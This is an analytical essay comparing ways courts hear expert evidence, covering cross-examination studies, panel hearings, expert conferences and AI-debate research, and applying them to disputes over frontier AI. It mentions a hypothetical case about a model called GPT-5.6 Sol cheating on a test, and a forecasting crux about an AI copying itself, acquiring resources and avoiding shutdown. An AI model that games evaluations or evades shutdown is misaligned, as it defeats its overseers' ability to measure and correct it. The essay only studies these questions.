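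The most encouraging result for cross-examination comes from Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*. They assigned 192 students to 32 mock juries of six. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals had caused his cancer, and each side's expert relied on a rat experiment. One experiment was sound, while the other had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed. The sound experiment supported the worker half the time and the company the other half. Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the sound experiment.

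Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, fees and history of testifying. Half the juries also heard a cross-examination about the flaws in the weaker experiment. This made individual jurors significantly more confident in the accurate verdict, according to the researchers' statistical model. The simple averages differed much less, by about one point on a 22-point scale, so the practical size of the benefit is uncertain.

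Discussion changed jurors' opinions of the experts more than cross-examination alone did. Before deliberating, jurors who had heard the scientific questions rated the two experts almost equally credible, at 4.52 out of 6 for the stronger and 4.45 for the weaker. Afterwards they rated them 5.07 and 3.52. Among jurors who had heard only the personal attacks, the gap after deliberation was much smaller, at 4.76 against 4.36. Some jurors seem to have understood the flaw and explained it to the rest. An agency or committee with several members could benefit in this way, unlike a judge sitting alone.

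Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. The others chose the wrong one or failed to agree within half an hour. One of the flaws was a missing control group, a type of flaw that jurors have recognised in other experiments too.

Cross-examination can reduce trust in an expert. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) presented jurors at a county courthouse with evidence from a forensic dentist. Questions about the subjectivity of his methods and his exposure to biasing information made him seem less credible. But the experiment did not vary whether his opinion was right. If the same questions would reduce a careful dentist's credibility as much as a careless one's, they make jurors more cautious but no better at choosing between experts.

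Evidence about AI contains both flaws that people notice and flaws they miss. If a study claims that a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology but has no comparison group without the chatbot, a regulator will probably see the problem once somebody explains it. In the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, the experts disagree about what the test measures, which is a question of construct validity. Cross-examination failed to clarify that kind of flaw in the 1999 experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with experts who question each other, so whether a panel would do better is unknown.

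### Judging debates between AI systems

AI researchers have run experiments on debate, using questions with known answers, to find out how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers while a human judges. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

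In early tests in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading-comprehension questions along with arguments for two competing answers. The arguments did not make the readers more accurate, even when each side could reply to the other.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about stories that the judge had not read. In a debate, one person defended the correct answer and another defended a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one person defended a single answer, which was correct half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

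In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model defended different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not see. A mark showed whether each of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Human judges chose the correct answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with a debate. For judges that were weaker language models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasion helped the debater defending the correct answer more than its opponent.

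The benefit of debate may depend on the kind of question. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also in 2024, tested debates on mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects, with weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Disputes over frontier AI combine the two situations, because a judge lacks both the records and the training to interpret them.

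In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues studied judges with strong prior beliefs, the group that had seemed hard to influence in Krauss's experiment. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about the disease. Participants were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one. The improvement was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5% for sceptics. Debate can therefore help people whose beliefs point the wrong way, but it helped them less. Factual beliefs about a disease are also easier to correct than a moral view about whether insanity should excuse a crime.

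These experiments show the value of hearing a second, opposing expert, but ordinary adversarial testimony already provides one. To test a panel, researchers would have to give every judge the same two experts and change only how the judge hears them. None of the debate studies did this. Their debaters also wrote no joint statement and had to defend an assigned answer to the end, whereas an expert on a panel is supposed to concede a point when the opponent is right. AI debaters, unlike many human experts, also have no employer to please or published opinion to protect.

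The reading tasks were also easier to judge because both debaters had seen the text containing the answer, and the software exposed false quotations. Judges have no such check in disputes over AI forecasts or confidential test records. The debaters were less capable than today's leading systems, so the results may not hold when a debater can make a false answer sound much more convincing.

The same method could test panel formats cheaply. Researchers could keep the questions and debaters fixed while varying how judges hear the evidence. Some judges would hear each debater's full case separately, and others would hear both debaters on one topic at a time and ask questions. Half of each group could also receive a joint statement. A smaller study could then test human experts, using AI test results for which later evidence had settled the correct interpretation.

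### The experiments compared

In this table, "partial" means that the researchers knew which evidence was stronger or flawed, although the case itself had no correct verdict.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Ground truth? | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera's mock-juror study, on Grantome | Panel or separate testimony, language, credentials, strength of evidence | Partial | Credentials swayed jurors after separate testimony but not after a panel |
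| Krauss and colleagues | Panel or traditional testimony, party-hired or court-appointed experts | No | No change in comprehension or verdicts; prior attitudes mattered |
| Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972 | One presenter or two opposing presenters | No | Two presenters reduced the effect of an initial expectation |
| Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973 | Partisan or neutral investigators, balance of the facts | Yes, the full set of facts | The weaker side searched harder, which made the case look closer |
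| Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980 | Partisan or neutral lawyer interviewing witnesses | Yes, the simulated fight | Testimony shifted towards the partisan lawyer's client |
| Block and colleagues, 2000 | Questions from parties or judge, what the opponent knew | Yes, the hidden fact | The judge did better when the opponent knew nothing about the fact, and the parties did better otherwise |
| Kovera and colleagues | Research quality, cues to quality, cross-examination | Partial | Cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to quality |
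| Levett and Kovera | Research quality, type of opposing expert | Partial | Jurors became sceptical of all the experts |
| Chorn and Kovera, summarised by Palo Alto University | Quality of a psychological test, informed cross-examination | Partial | Cross-examination did not help jurors judge the test |
| Salerno and colleagues | Cross-examination with or without questions about the science | Partial | Scientific questions helped, especially once jurors deliberated |
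| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Two human debaters or one consultant | Yes | Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | AI debate, a single AI consultant or no help | Yes | Human accuracy was 88% with debate and 60% without help |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI debate, consultancy or direct answers, across several subjects | Yes | Debate beat consultancy, but did not always beat answering alone |
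| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Two AI advisers or one, judges' prior beliefs | Yes | Debate improved accuracy, least of all for sceptics |

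## What courts that use panel hearings report

Courts and tribunals have held panel hearings for decades, with real experts and real consequences for the parties. Studies of those hearings have mostly relied on participants' opinions. Judges are enthusiastic, lawyers and experts somewhat less so, and most participants agree that panels shorten the hearing. But no court study had known correct answers to compare with the judges' findings, so none can show that judges reach more accurate findings after hearing a panel.

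### Who answered the surveys

In a survey published in 1999, Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby asked Australian judges about expert evidence in general. About half replied (244 judges), and 35% called bias the most serious problem. Edmond (2009), in *Merton and the Hot Tub*, writes that judges and law reformers responded by concentrating on partisanship. But the survey measured judges' impressions, and a judge who hears two experts disagree may blame partisanship when the field itself is divided.

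Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006), which reviewed decisions by federal government bodies, evaluated panels in about 2005 by trying them in nearly 50 selected cases, in an area of its work that was mostly injury and illness claims. It recorded statistics and collected opinions from tribunal members, lawyers and experts. Its president, Justice Garry Downes, told a meeting of barristers that the results showed panels to be "generally effective and broadly liked, even by lawyers". He chose not to recite the figures and did not mention a response rate.

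Downes was less worried about bias than the judges in the 1999 survey. In 32 years of questioning experts as a barrister and four of listening to them on the tribunal, he had seen very few deliberately shape their evidence to suit a client. He and the judges could both be right, because experts can be biased without realising it, as the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment were when they shifted their scores.

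Genn (2012), in *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*, studied the first 18 months of the English pilot of panel hearings. The parties in about 18 cases agreed to a panel, but most of the cases settled and only three had reached trial with a panel. Those three concerned the quality of some vehicles, damage to a cargo and the position of a boundary. Genn received 16 questionnaires from the judges, lawyers and experts, out of a possible 21 if each trial had one judge, two experts, two solicitors and two barristers. New Law Journal's *Hot Tub Trial* (2012) rejects the statement that neither surveyor in the boundary case returned a questionnaire, so the number of replies is in dispute.

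The Civil Justice Council ran three surveys in 2016. It approached about 50 judges, and 14 replied. Seven of them had ordered a panel, and six answered the questions about results. The Council circulated the other two surveys, for lawyers and experts, through blogs, conferences and professional bodies, so their response rates are unknown. Only four of the 33 lawyers who replied had seen a panel in an English or Welsh court, while 21 had seen one in arbitration. Of the 51 experts who replied, 22 had testified on a panel in an English court.

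Nobody appears to have published a larger survey of judges, lawyers and experts since then. *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* (Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, 2018) reviews what is known about panels in the United Kingdom, including what published judgments show, and describes the evidence that panels work as "largely anecdotal and impressionistic".

### Time and cost

The Council asked whether panels achieved four aims better than other ways of hearing experts. This table shows how many in each group said yes.

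| Aim | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time at the hearing | 6 of 6 | 18 of 32 | 37 of 51 |
| Saving the parties money | 2 of 6 | 9 of 32 | 23 of 51 |
| Improving the quality of expert evidence | 5 of 6 | 27 of 32 | 30 of 51 |
| Helping the court decide disputed expert issues | 6 of 6 | 30 of 32 | 36 of 51 |

The evidence on hearing time is the most convincing. In a 2011 case about the care of a disabled child, the judge thought that a panel of three experts had finished in four hours what might have taken two days. The judge in *Fluor v ZPMC* estimated that the panels took three days instead of five, and Mr Justice Roth thought that the *Streetmap* economists took one day instead of two. These are guesses about hearings that never happened, but all three judges thought that panels saved time. In *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, Jackson (2016) reports that Jim Delany,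 an Australian barrister who urges caution about panels, also accepts that they save hearing time.

Lawyers were less sure that panels saved time, but five of the 14 who did not report a saving had been in hearings where the experts went through a full cross-examination as well as the panel. A court that adds a panel to the usual procedure, instead of replacing part of it, shouldn't expect to finish sooner.

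Shorter hearings did not reliably save the parties money. Solicitors in the Manchester pilot said that experts charge for whole days, so finishing at lunchtime doesn't reduce the bill. By the time of the hearing, the parties have also paid for the reports, the expert conference and most of the lawyers' preparation. One respondent put the saving at £7,000 to £10,000, while another thought the panel had increased costs. The judge's extra preparation also moves some of the cost from the parties to the public.

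Genn had planned to find out whether an order for a panel encourages parties to settle. None of the lawyers who answered the Council's question about this said it had. Judge Waksman, who led the pilot, mentions one building case that settled shortly after the experts testified, but most civil cases settle anyway.

The time that panel hearings save could matter more than the money in frontier AI disputes, because the evidence goes out of date quickly. But the hearing may be only a small part of the delay if the parties spend months arguing over who can see the test records.

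### Clarity, quality and rigour

Judges and lawyers in the pilot generally found it easier to compare experts who testified together. In the boundary case, the surveyors disagreed by only about 10 centimetres. A solicitor for the losing side said that some understanding might have disappeared if they had answered the same point an hour or more apart. In the cargo case, where the experts had tested goods for a damaging substance, the judge valued the chance to check that he understood their procedures and what conclusions those procedures could support. A judge would need to make the same checks with an AI capability evaluation.

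In the Council's surveys, 84% of the lawyers thought that panels improved the quality of the evidence, compared with 59% of the experts. The experts may have noticed technical omissions that the lawyers missed. The two groups' answers are not directly comparable, however, because about two-thirds of the lawyers had seen panels in arbitration, compared with fewer than half of the experts.

When asked whether experts give more neutral evidence on a panel, 22 of the 50 experts said yes, 21 said no and seven could not tell. This fits Perillo and colleagues' experiment, in which panel experts stayed as partisan as the others. More of the 50 experts thought that panels made their evidence easier for the court to understand (31 of 50) and let them express their views better (29 of 50).

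Genn also asked whether panels tested the evidence more or less rigorously than ordinary testimony. In the vehicle case, the judge and the winning side's solicitor thought the panel was more rigorous, but the losing side's solicitor and both barristers thought it was less so. Barristers in the other two cases also thought the panel was somewhat less rigorous. The barristers may have been defending their own role, since a panel gives much of their questioning to the judge. But they may also have known about weaknesses in the evidence that nobody raised and the judge didn't notice.

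Many respondents to the Council's surveys had not experienced the full procedure. Only 15 of 49 experts said the judge had invited them to question the other expert directly, and 30 of 49 said the judge had not alternated the order in which the experts answered. The surveys are therefore better evidence about panels as English judges and arbitrators ran them than about how well the method could work.

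### Why these results do not measure accuracy

All six judges said that panels helped them decide disputed expert issues. This is weak evidence that panels made their decisions more accurate, because a judge whom a panel had misled would probably say the same. Neither the surveys nor the pilot checked a judge's conclusion against an answer known from another source.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The Council reports that 83% of the judges (five out of six) thought panels improved the quality of expert evidence. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to nearly 100% even if they were a random sample of judges who use panels. They were not, because more than two-thirds of the judges approached did not reply, and judges who like panels have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them.

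Genn acknowledged that her evidence was slim, but saw significant benefits for "the quality of judicial decision-making". Her questionnaires support the narrower claim that judges found the evidence easier to compare. An article in New Law Journal called it curious that a report with so little data supported a change to the court rules. But Genn recommended making the procedure optional, so a judge who finds it unhelpful can stop using it.

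In a few types of case, courts could better check whether panel hearings lead to the right answer. A valuer's estimate can be compared with the price if the property later sells, as long as the market has not moved much. An accident reconstruction can be compared with video footage that the experts never saw. To teach lawyers about the method, the Manchester judges had two forensic accountants go through ordinary cross-examination and then repeat the exercise as a panel. If the judges had used a case with a known answer and shown each version to a separate audience, they could have measured which audience got it right.

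### The supporters' case

Supporters mostly argue from their experience of panels. Justice Peter McClellan, who promoted the method in New South Wales, describes it as a co-operative effort by the judge, lawyers and experts to identify the issues and resolve them where possible. When they can't resolve an issue, the experts answer each other directly instead of through lawyers' questions.

Justice Rares emphasises that panel hearings discipline experts. Each expert knows that a colleague can expose a poor answer immediately, so they tend to move quickly to the points on which they really disagree. An engineer in the Manchester pilot, who had been testifying for 43 years, said the panel was an improvement because he could explain his objection to the judge himself. In an ordinary trial, he had to explain it to a barrister, who might need several attempts to put it to the other expert.

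Jackson says that judges in New South Wales told him panels had restored experts to their proper role of helping the court and ended the contest between each expert and a hostile lawyer. Australian practitioners added that panels kept flawed expert evidence from going unchallenged. He accepts that judges have to prepare more thoroughly for panels, but argues that they must master the expert evidence eventually, and that doing so before the hearing makes the judgment easier to write.

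Justice Peter Garling, who used panels as both a barrister and a judge, makes the boldest claim. He believes that they have led to better decisions in New South Wales, and that experts who merely argue for their client have largely disappeared from its courts. But Edmond explains that from the late 1990s, Australian courts also adopted codes of conduct that require experts to put their duty to the court first. The codes may have made experts less partisan, or experts may have learned to hide their partisanship better. Garling's experience isn't enough to rule out either explanation.

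Downes defends panels against a different reform, the use of a single expert. In one case he discusses, two doctors looked at the same X-ray. One said it was obvious that a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in the patient's lungs, and the other saw only normal variation. A court with one expert might have appointed either doctor, and its choice would have decided the case without anyone knowing. With two experts, the judge still faces a hard decision but can see that it is hard.

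### What the critics say, and the replies

The evaluated hearings were rarely typical. Judges in the Manchester pilot avoided panels where an expert's credibility or independence was in doubt, and both parties had to consent. The pilot therefore left out the cases where partisanship was likely to be worst. Consent was also common in the Council's survey. Of 29 lawyers, 22 said that the parties and the court had agreed to the panel, and three said that the court had imposed it over an objection. An AI company under investigation by a regulator might well object to a panel.

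Supporters reply that panels have worked in many kinds of case. Waksman recalls orders for panels of valuers, engineers, accountants and handwriting experts, and says that nobody rejected the method just because the issues were too complex. Jackson quotes a construction court judge, a self-described fan of panels, who uses them as a rule, not an exception. The judge's good experience therefore does not come from picking the easy cases, but it is the experience of only one judge who already favours the method.

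Many of the favourable accounts come from people who introduced the method or chose to use it. Downes presided over the tribunal whose evaluation he praised, and Waksman led the pilot he summarises. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, describes a study of experts who had appeared before Western Australia's State Administrative Tribunal. Of the 63 experts invited, 53 took part, and they were overwhelmingly positive. But the researcher was a member of the tribunal, and experts who expected to appear there again had a reason to answer favourably.

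Genn's best answer to this criticism is that people on the losing side liked the process too. In the boundary case, both of the losing side's lawyers found it more efficient and focused. Jackson notes that most of the hostile judges and lawyers have never used a panel. This may be because experience wins people over, or because people who dislike the idea avoid it. In an informal poll at a set of construction barristers' chambers, seven of the 15 who replied liked panels, three were hostile, four did not say either way and one had forgotten that the procedure existed.

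Several experts told the Civil Justice Council that panels favour confident speakers. One said that whoever dominates wins. Another, who knew the opposing expert, became more talkative as that expert went quiet. A lawyer had seen an expert defer to a more senior colleague, and another lawyer thought judges found it harder to recognise a well-coached expert on a panel than under cross-examination. AI disputes would be vulnerable to these problems because some likely witnesses constantly give interviews and speeches, while others spend their days running tests.

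Ordinary cross-examination also rewards fluent witnesses, and a good chair can limit the advantage. A judge in Singapore let experts raise a hand to comment out of turn, then asked the others whether they agreed. The expert who described this procedure thought it worked well but that it still favoured the most fluent and best prepared. Mock jurors in Kovera's study relied less on credentials after watching a panel, but this doesn't show that they would also discount a confident manner.

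A panel may also leave shared assumptions untested, because the agenda covers only what the experts dispute. One lawyer told the Council that a judge had refused to allow cross-examination on points that seemed agreed in the joint report. In the invented lawsuit over GPT-5.6 Sol, Dr Reed and Dr Dunn both rely on METR's figures for how long each task takes a skilled person, and neither disputes them. If those figures are wrong, all three estimates of the time horizon are wrong too. Adversarial testimony would not necessarily help, since a lawyer usually learns where to attack from the party's own expert, but the lawyer would at least be free to ask about the figures. The Council suggested that judges consider inviting lawyers' questions after each topic, which would preserve some of that freedom.

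According to Jackson, Delany mainly objects that lawyers lose control over how an important part of their case is presented. He concedes that panels can be very effective if everyone does their job properly, and can help a judge with complex scientific issues. Some of the lawyers in the Council's survey saw a benefit in losing control, because the truth emerged more easily when barristers could not steer away from awkward subjects. Another complained that panels let very poor experts escape a searching cross-examination. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, hostile questions catch some experts who hide evidence but also discredit honest ones, so both views could be right.

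Edmond argues that the reforms may have been weakened by their reliance on a conventional image of science. Reformers hope that experts, once free of the lawyers, will follow norms such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942 as part of an "ethos of science". Edmond's observations also suggest that the adversarial contest continues. In most of the sessions he watched, the experts first explained their views fairly informally, and then the lawyers took over and began to cross-examine. Lawyers were sometimes unsure how hard they could press, and experts how freely they could speak.

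Edmond and colleagues accept that panels can work well when skilled people run them, but doubt that enough is known to extend them widely to general civil courts. Much of the evidence comes from specialist courts and tribunals whose decision-makers know something about the experts' field. At the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, for example, a professor of pharmacology sat with Downes as a tribunal member when he heard a dispute over chlorine-free chemicals for swimming pools. An AI regulator with technical staff could arrange something similar more easily than a general court.

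### Sixteen experts and eight elephants

A 2005 case before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal shows the method's effect on a technical dispute most clearly. Zoos in Melbourne and Sydney wanted to import eight Asian elephants, and an animal welfare charity challenged the government's permission. Sixteen experts with doctorates in fields related to animal behaviour testified. One group had worked in zoos and the other had studied animals in the wild. A senior barrister in the case told the tribunal that the experts' views were highly polarised.

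The tribunal first asked the experts to meet and write down what they agreed on and what they disputed. Two of them were the head of wildlife at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and the director of an association of zoos. They lived in different parts of the United Kingdom and could meet only by telephone. They had little guidance from the lawyers but produced a document of several pages. Both wanted better conditions for captive elephants, and they agreed on the uses and limits of two earlier reports on the subject. They disagreed about the benefits of importing and breeding elephants, and about whether zoo elephants should breed earlier than they would in the wild.

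At the hearing, each expert summarised their position on the disputed points. The experts then questioned one another, tribunal members asked questions throughout, and the lawyers for the three parties asked their questions last. Up to four experts testified at a time, and one testified by telephone from New Delhi. The tribunal heard all sixteen experts in four days.

The panel did not reconcile the two groups, but it cleared away points on which they had never really disagreed and showed how their careers had shaped their views. Downes argues that a single expert would have come from one of the two backgrounds and could not have presented the other side's views fairly. AI researchers are similarly divided between those who work at the leading companies and those who study the companies' systems from outside. The comparison is imperfect because the elephant experts could discuss the same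 published reports, while an outside AI researcher may never have seen the records an insider relies on.

The tribunal allowed the imports in 2006, subject to conditions. Elephants then bred successfully, and the first calf was born at the Sydney zoo in 2009. Forecasts about whether zoo breeding would succeed can now be checked, but nobody appears to have checked which of the sixteen experts forecast best. The tribunal also had to decide whether the benefits of breeding justify keeping elephants in a zoo, which is partly a question of values that the birth of a calf can't settle.

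### A bushfire, and a panel of neutral scientists

Justice Jack Forrest used expert conferences and panels in a much larger case, the Kilmore East bushfire class action, which went to a trial of more than 200 days. In February 2009, a power line broke near Kilmore East in Victoria, Australia, and the resulting fire killed 119 people. The victims blamed metal fatigue in a line that lacked a device to dampen vibration, while the electricity company argued that lightning had damaged the line.

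Panels suit a dispute like this because both sides' engineers can examine the same broken metal and explain what each theory predicts. But the parties settled in 2014 for almost A$500 million before the judge gave judgment. He therefore made no finding about the cause that could be checked against other evidence, and the settlement doesn't show how much the panels contributed to it. Delany later gave the Civil Justice Council extensive materials on the case's use of panels, and in June 2016 he gave a London lecture subtitled "Approach with Caution".

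An American court appointed its own neutral experts in a scientific dispute of similar size. Thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had made them ill. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating the federal lawsuits, appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reviewed the research and material from both sides, and reported in late 1998 that the research did not show that implants caused the immune-system and connective tissue diseases at issue. Lawyers for both sides could then question them.

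The conclusion has some independent support, because a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reached much the same view in 1999. The two expert groups read the same studies, so their agreement doesn't prove the conclusion correct, but it is stronger support than anyone can offer for Kilmore East. Although the four scientists were neutrally appointed, the women's lawyers still objected that one of them had financial links with a manufacturer.

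Neutral scientists can review a large body of published research and say what it supports, which might work for a general question such as whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology. A panel of opposing experts is better suited to a dispute over one set of facts, such as a broken power line or METR's test runs. The implant panel took about two years, and a panel that spent that long on one frontier model would probably report after the developer had replaced it.

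## Expert meetings before a hearing: agreement, shared error and AI risk

Experts who agree before a hearing, as two did by telephone in the elephant case, save time but may still be wrong. They may have agreed because one found a mistake in the other's work, because they compromised, or because the less confident one gave in. The joint statement could look the same in each case.

Experiments using questions with known answers show that discussion can make people more accurate, but it can also make their answers more alike without bringing them closer to the truth. On long-range questions about AI risk, two months of paid discussion hardly changed either side's views.

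### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose two experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore cuts the variance by 50% when the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 10% when ρ is 0.8.

Adding more experts hardly helps when their errors are strongly correlated. The variance of the average of n experts' estimates is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below 0.8σ² when ρ is 0.8. The average of a hundred such experts is therefore less accurate than the average of two independent ones, which has a variance of 0.5σ².

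Experts share errors when they rely on the same data, training or assumptions, as Dr Reed and Dr Dunn do when they both use METR's task times. Suppose an honest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon has a typical error of 5 hours. If the two experts' errors are independent, their estimates will typically differ by about 7 hours, and the average will be wrong by about 3.5. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the estimates will differ by only about 3 hours but the average will be wrong by about 4.7, so the judge would see closer agreement but get a less accurate answer.

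Splitting the difference at a meeting adds nothing, because the judge could have worked out the midpoint without it. It also hides how far apart the experts were, which was a clue to the uncertainty. If one expert simply gives in, the judge loses the benefit of averaging, and if the experts' errors are independent, the typical error rises from 3.5 hours back to 5.

A meeting improves accuracy when someone brings new information or spots a mistake. Someone could spot a mistake that both experts have made, but each expert has little reason to question an assumption that the other accepts.

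### Private estimates before discussion

In an open meeting, people often shift their views toward whoever speaks first or sounds most certain. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to prevent this. Each expert answers privately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons. The experts then revise their answers privately, and the process may run for several rounds.

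The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and a level of confidence that the truth lies in that range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's figures without names, and the experts discuss why the figures differ but don't have to agree. They then make a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the results.

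In the late 1960s, Norman Dalkey of RAND tested Delphi on students, using factual questions with known answers. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 2001 review of later research, Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They beat the simple average of people's first answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two.

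But showing people each other's answers doesn't always help. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let some of them see others' answers. Those students' answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but their average answer did not get more accurate. A judge who took their confidence as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

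Open discussion worked much better in a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone answered alone, then groups of five talked and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers. These groups may have done better than Lorenz's students because they shared reasons as well as numbers, although Dalkey's discussion groups could share reasons too.

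Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on questions closer to real expert work. Seventy-six people with varied knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, in eight groups, predicted 14 future measurements there. The group averages were almost always closer to the measured values than individuals' estimates were, and discussion improved the estimates further. The test didn't include an open meeting for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from IDEA's private rounds.

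None of these participants had a client, and their groups were larger than a typical pair of opposing experts. An expert conference resembles the structured methods in that the experts write their reports before they meet. However, each expert writes for one side, and they then negotiate a joint statement instead of giving a second set of private estimates. A court could easily ask each expert for a figure and a range before the conference and again afterwards.

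### Colorado's water courts

Colorado requires opposing experts to meet but does not make them testify together, so its water courts could show what expert conferences achieve without a panel. These courts decide disputes over rights to rivers and groundwater. In 2006, during a long drought, enforcement of older water rights forced hundreds of high-capacity wells along the South Platte River to shut down. The public complained that the courts were slow and expensive, and the state's chief justice set up a committee to improve them.

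The committee drew on a survey by Masid (2007), in *Reforming the culture of partiality*, of 74 judges and other officials who decide water disputes in many jurisdictions. *Adversarial Collaboration* (Snyder, Luecke and Thorson, 2013) reports that 59% said they frequently met adversarial bias in expert testimony, and 69% said opposing experts' views were fundamentally irreconcilable. Of the respondents, 35.8% thought someone had edited the content of expert reports, and 31.3% were unsure. The survey came before Colorado's reform, so it shows why judges wanted change but not whether the reform worked.

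The state's supreme court adopted Water Court Rule 11 in February 2009 for cases filed from July of that year. The experts must meet twice without the parties or their lawyers, once after the party seeking a ruling has disclosed its evidence and again after its opponents have disclosed theirs. They have 21 days after the second meeting to produce a joint report. Each expert also signs a declaration of independence, and may adopt someone else's suggested change to an opinion only after independently judging it correct.

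The rule treats what the experts say at the meetings as part of settlement negotiations, so nobody can use it in court. An expert can therefore admit a doubt without hearing it repeated in cross-examination. But the judge can't find out whether an expert changed position because of a good argument or because of pressure.

The committee's experts subcommittee considered and rejected panel hearings and a limit of one expert per issue. Some leading law firms opposed even the rule Colorado adopted, objecting in particular to meetings without lawyers.

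Evidence of the effects is thin. Snyder and colleagues found no case that had gone to trial under the rule by 2013. Hydrologists and engineers told them the meetings clarified disputes and sometimes led to a settlement. One person thought success could depend on whether the chair could lead a friendly discussion. Another worried that the rule made pretrial work more complicated and costly. The official comment on the rule suggests that the expert for the party seeking the ruling should chair, which gives one side some control over the conversation, whereas IDEA gives that job to a facilitator.

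A settlement doesn't show that the experts were right. Shared error is a particular danger in these cases because expert opinions usually depend on a hydrologic model, a simplified mathematical description of a river or aquifer. If both experts accept the same model, they may agree on a wrong prediction. Snyder and colleagues add that only the people who build such a model can fully see how it works, which is also true of many AI systems.

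Water experts have an advantage over AI forecasters because they can check how well a model would have predicted past flows. Researchers could also compare the predictions in Colorado's joint reports with what later happened in the rivers, to test whether the meetings made experts more accurate.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Snyder and colleagues compare Colorado's meetings to adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree write or do research together. Such projects do not reliably change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that the work had shown when each theory holds.

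The closest thing to an expert conference on frontier AI is an adversarial collaboration run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

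The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two specialists in subjects relevant to the risks. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes.

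| Estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement overstates the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and policymakers were paying more attention to the risks.

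Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate, since by the end each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult and would require many things to go wrong quickly. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group thought that controlling a system much more capable than humans was a hard, unsolved problem, and that competition would make developers careless.

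The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which events would settle by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

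Part of the reason is that a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic therefore can't consistently expect to be persuaded by 2030. Someone whose estimate is 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%.

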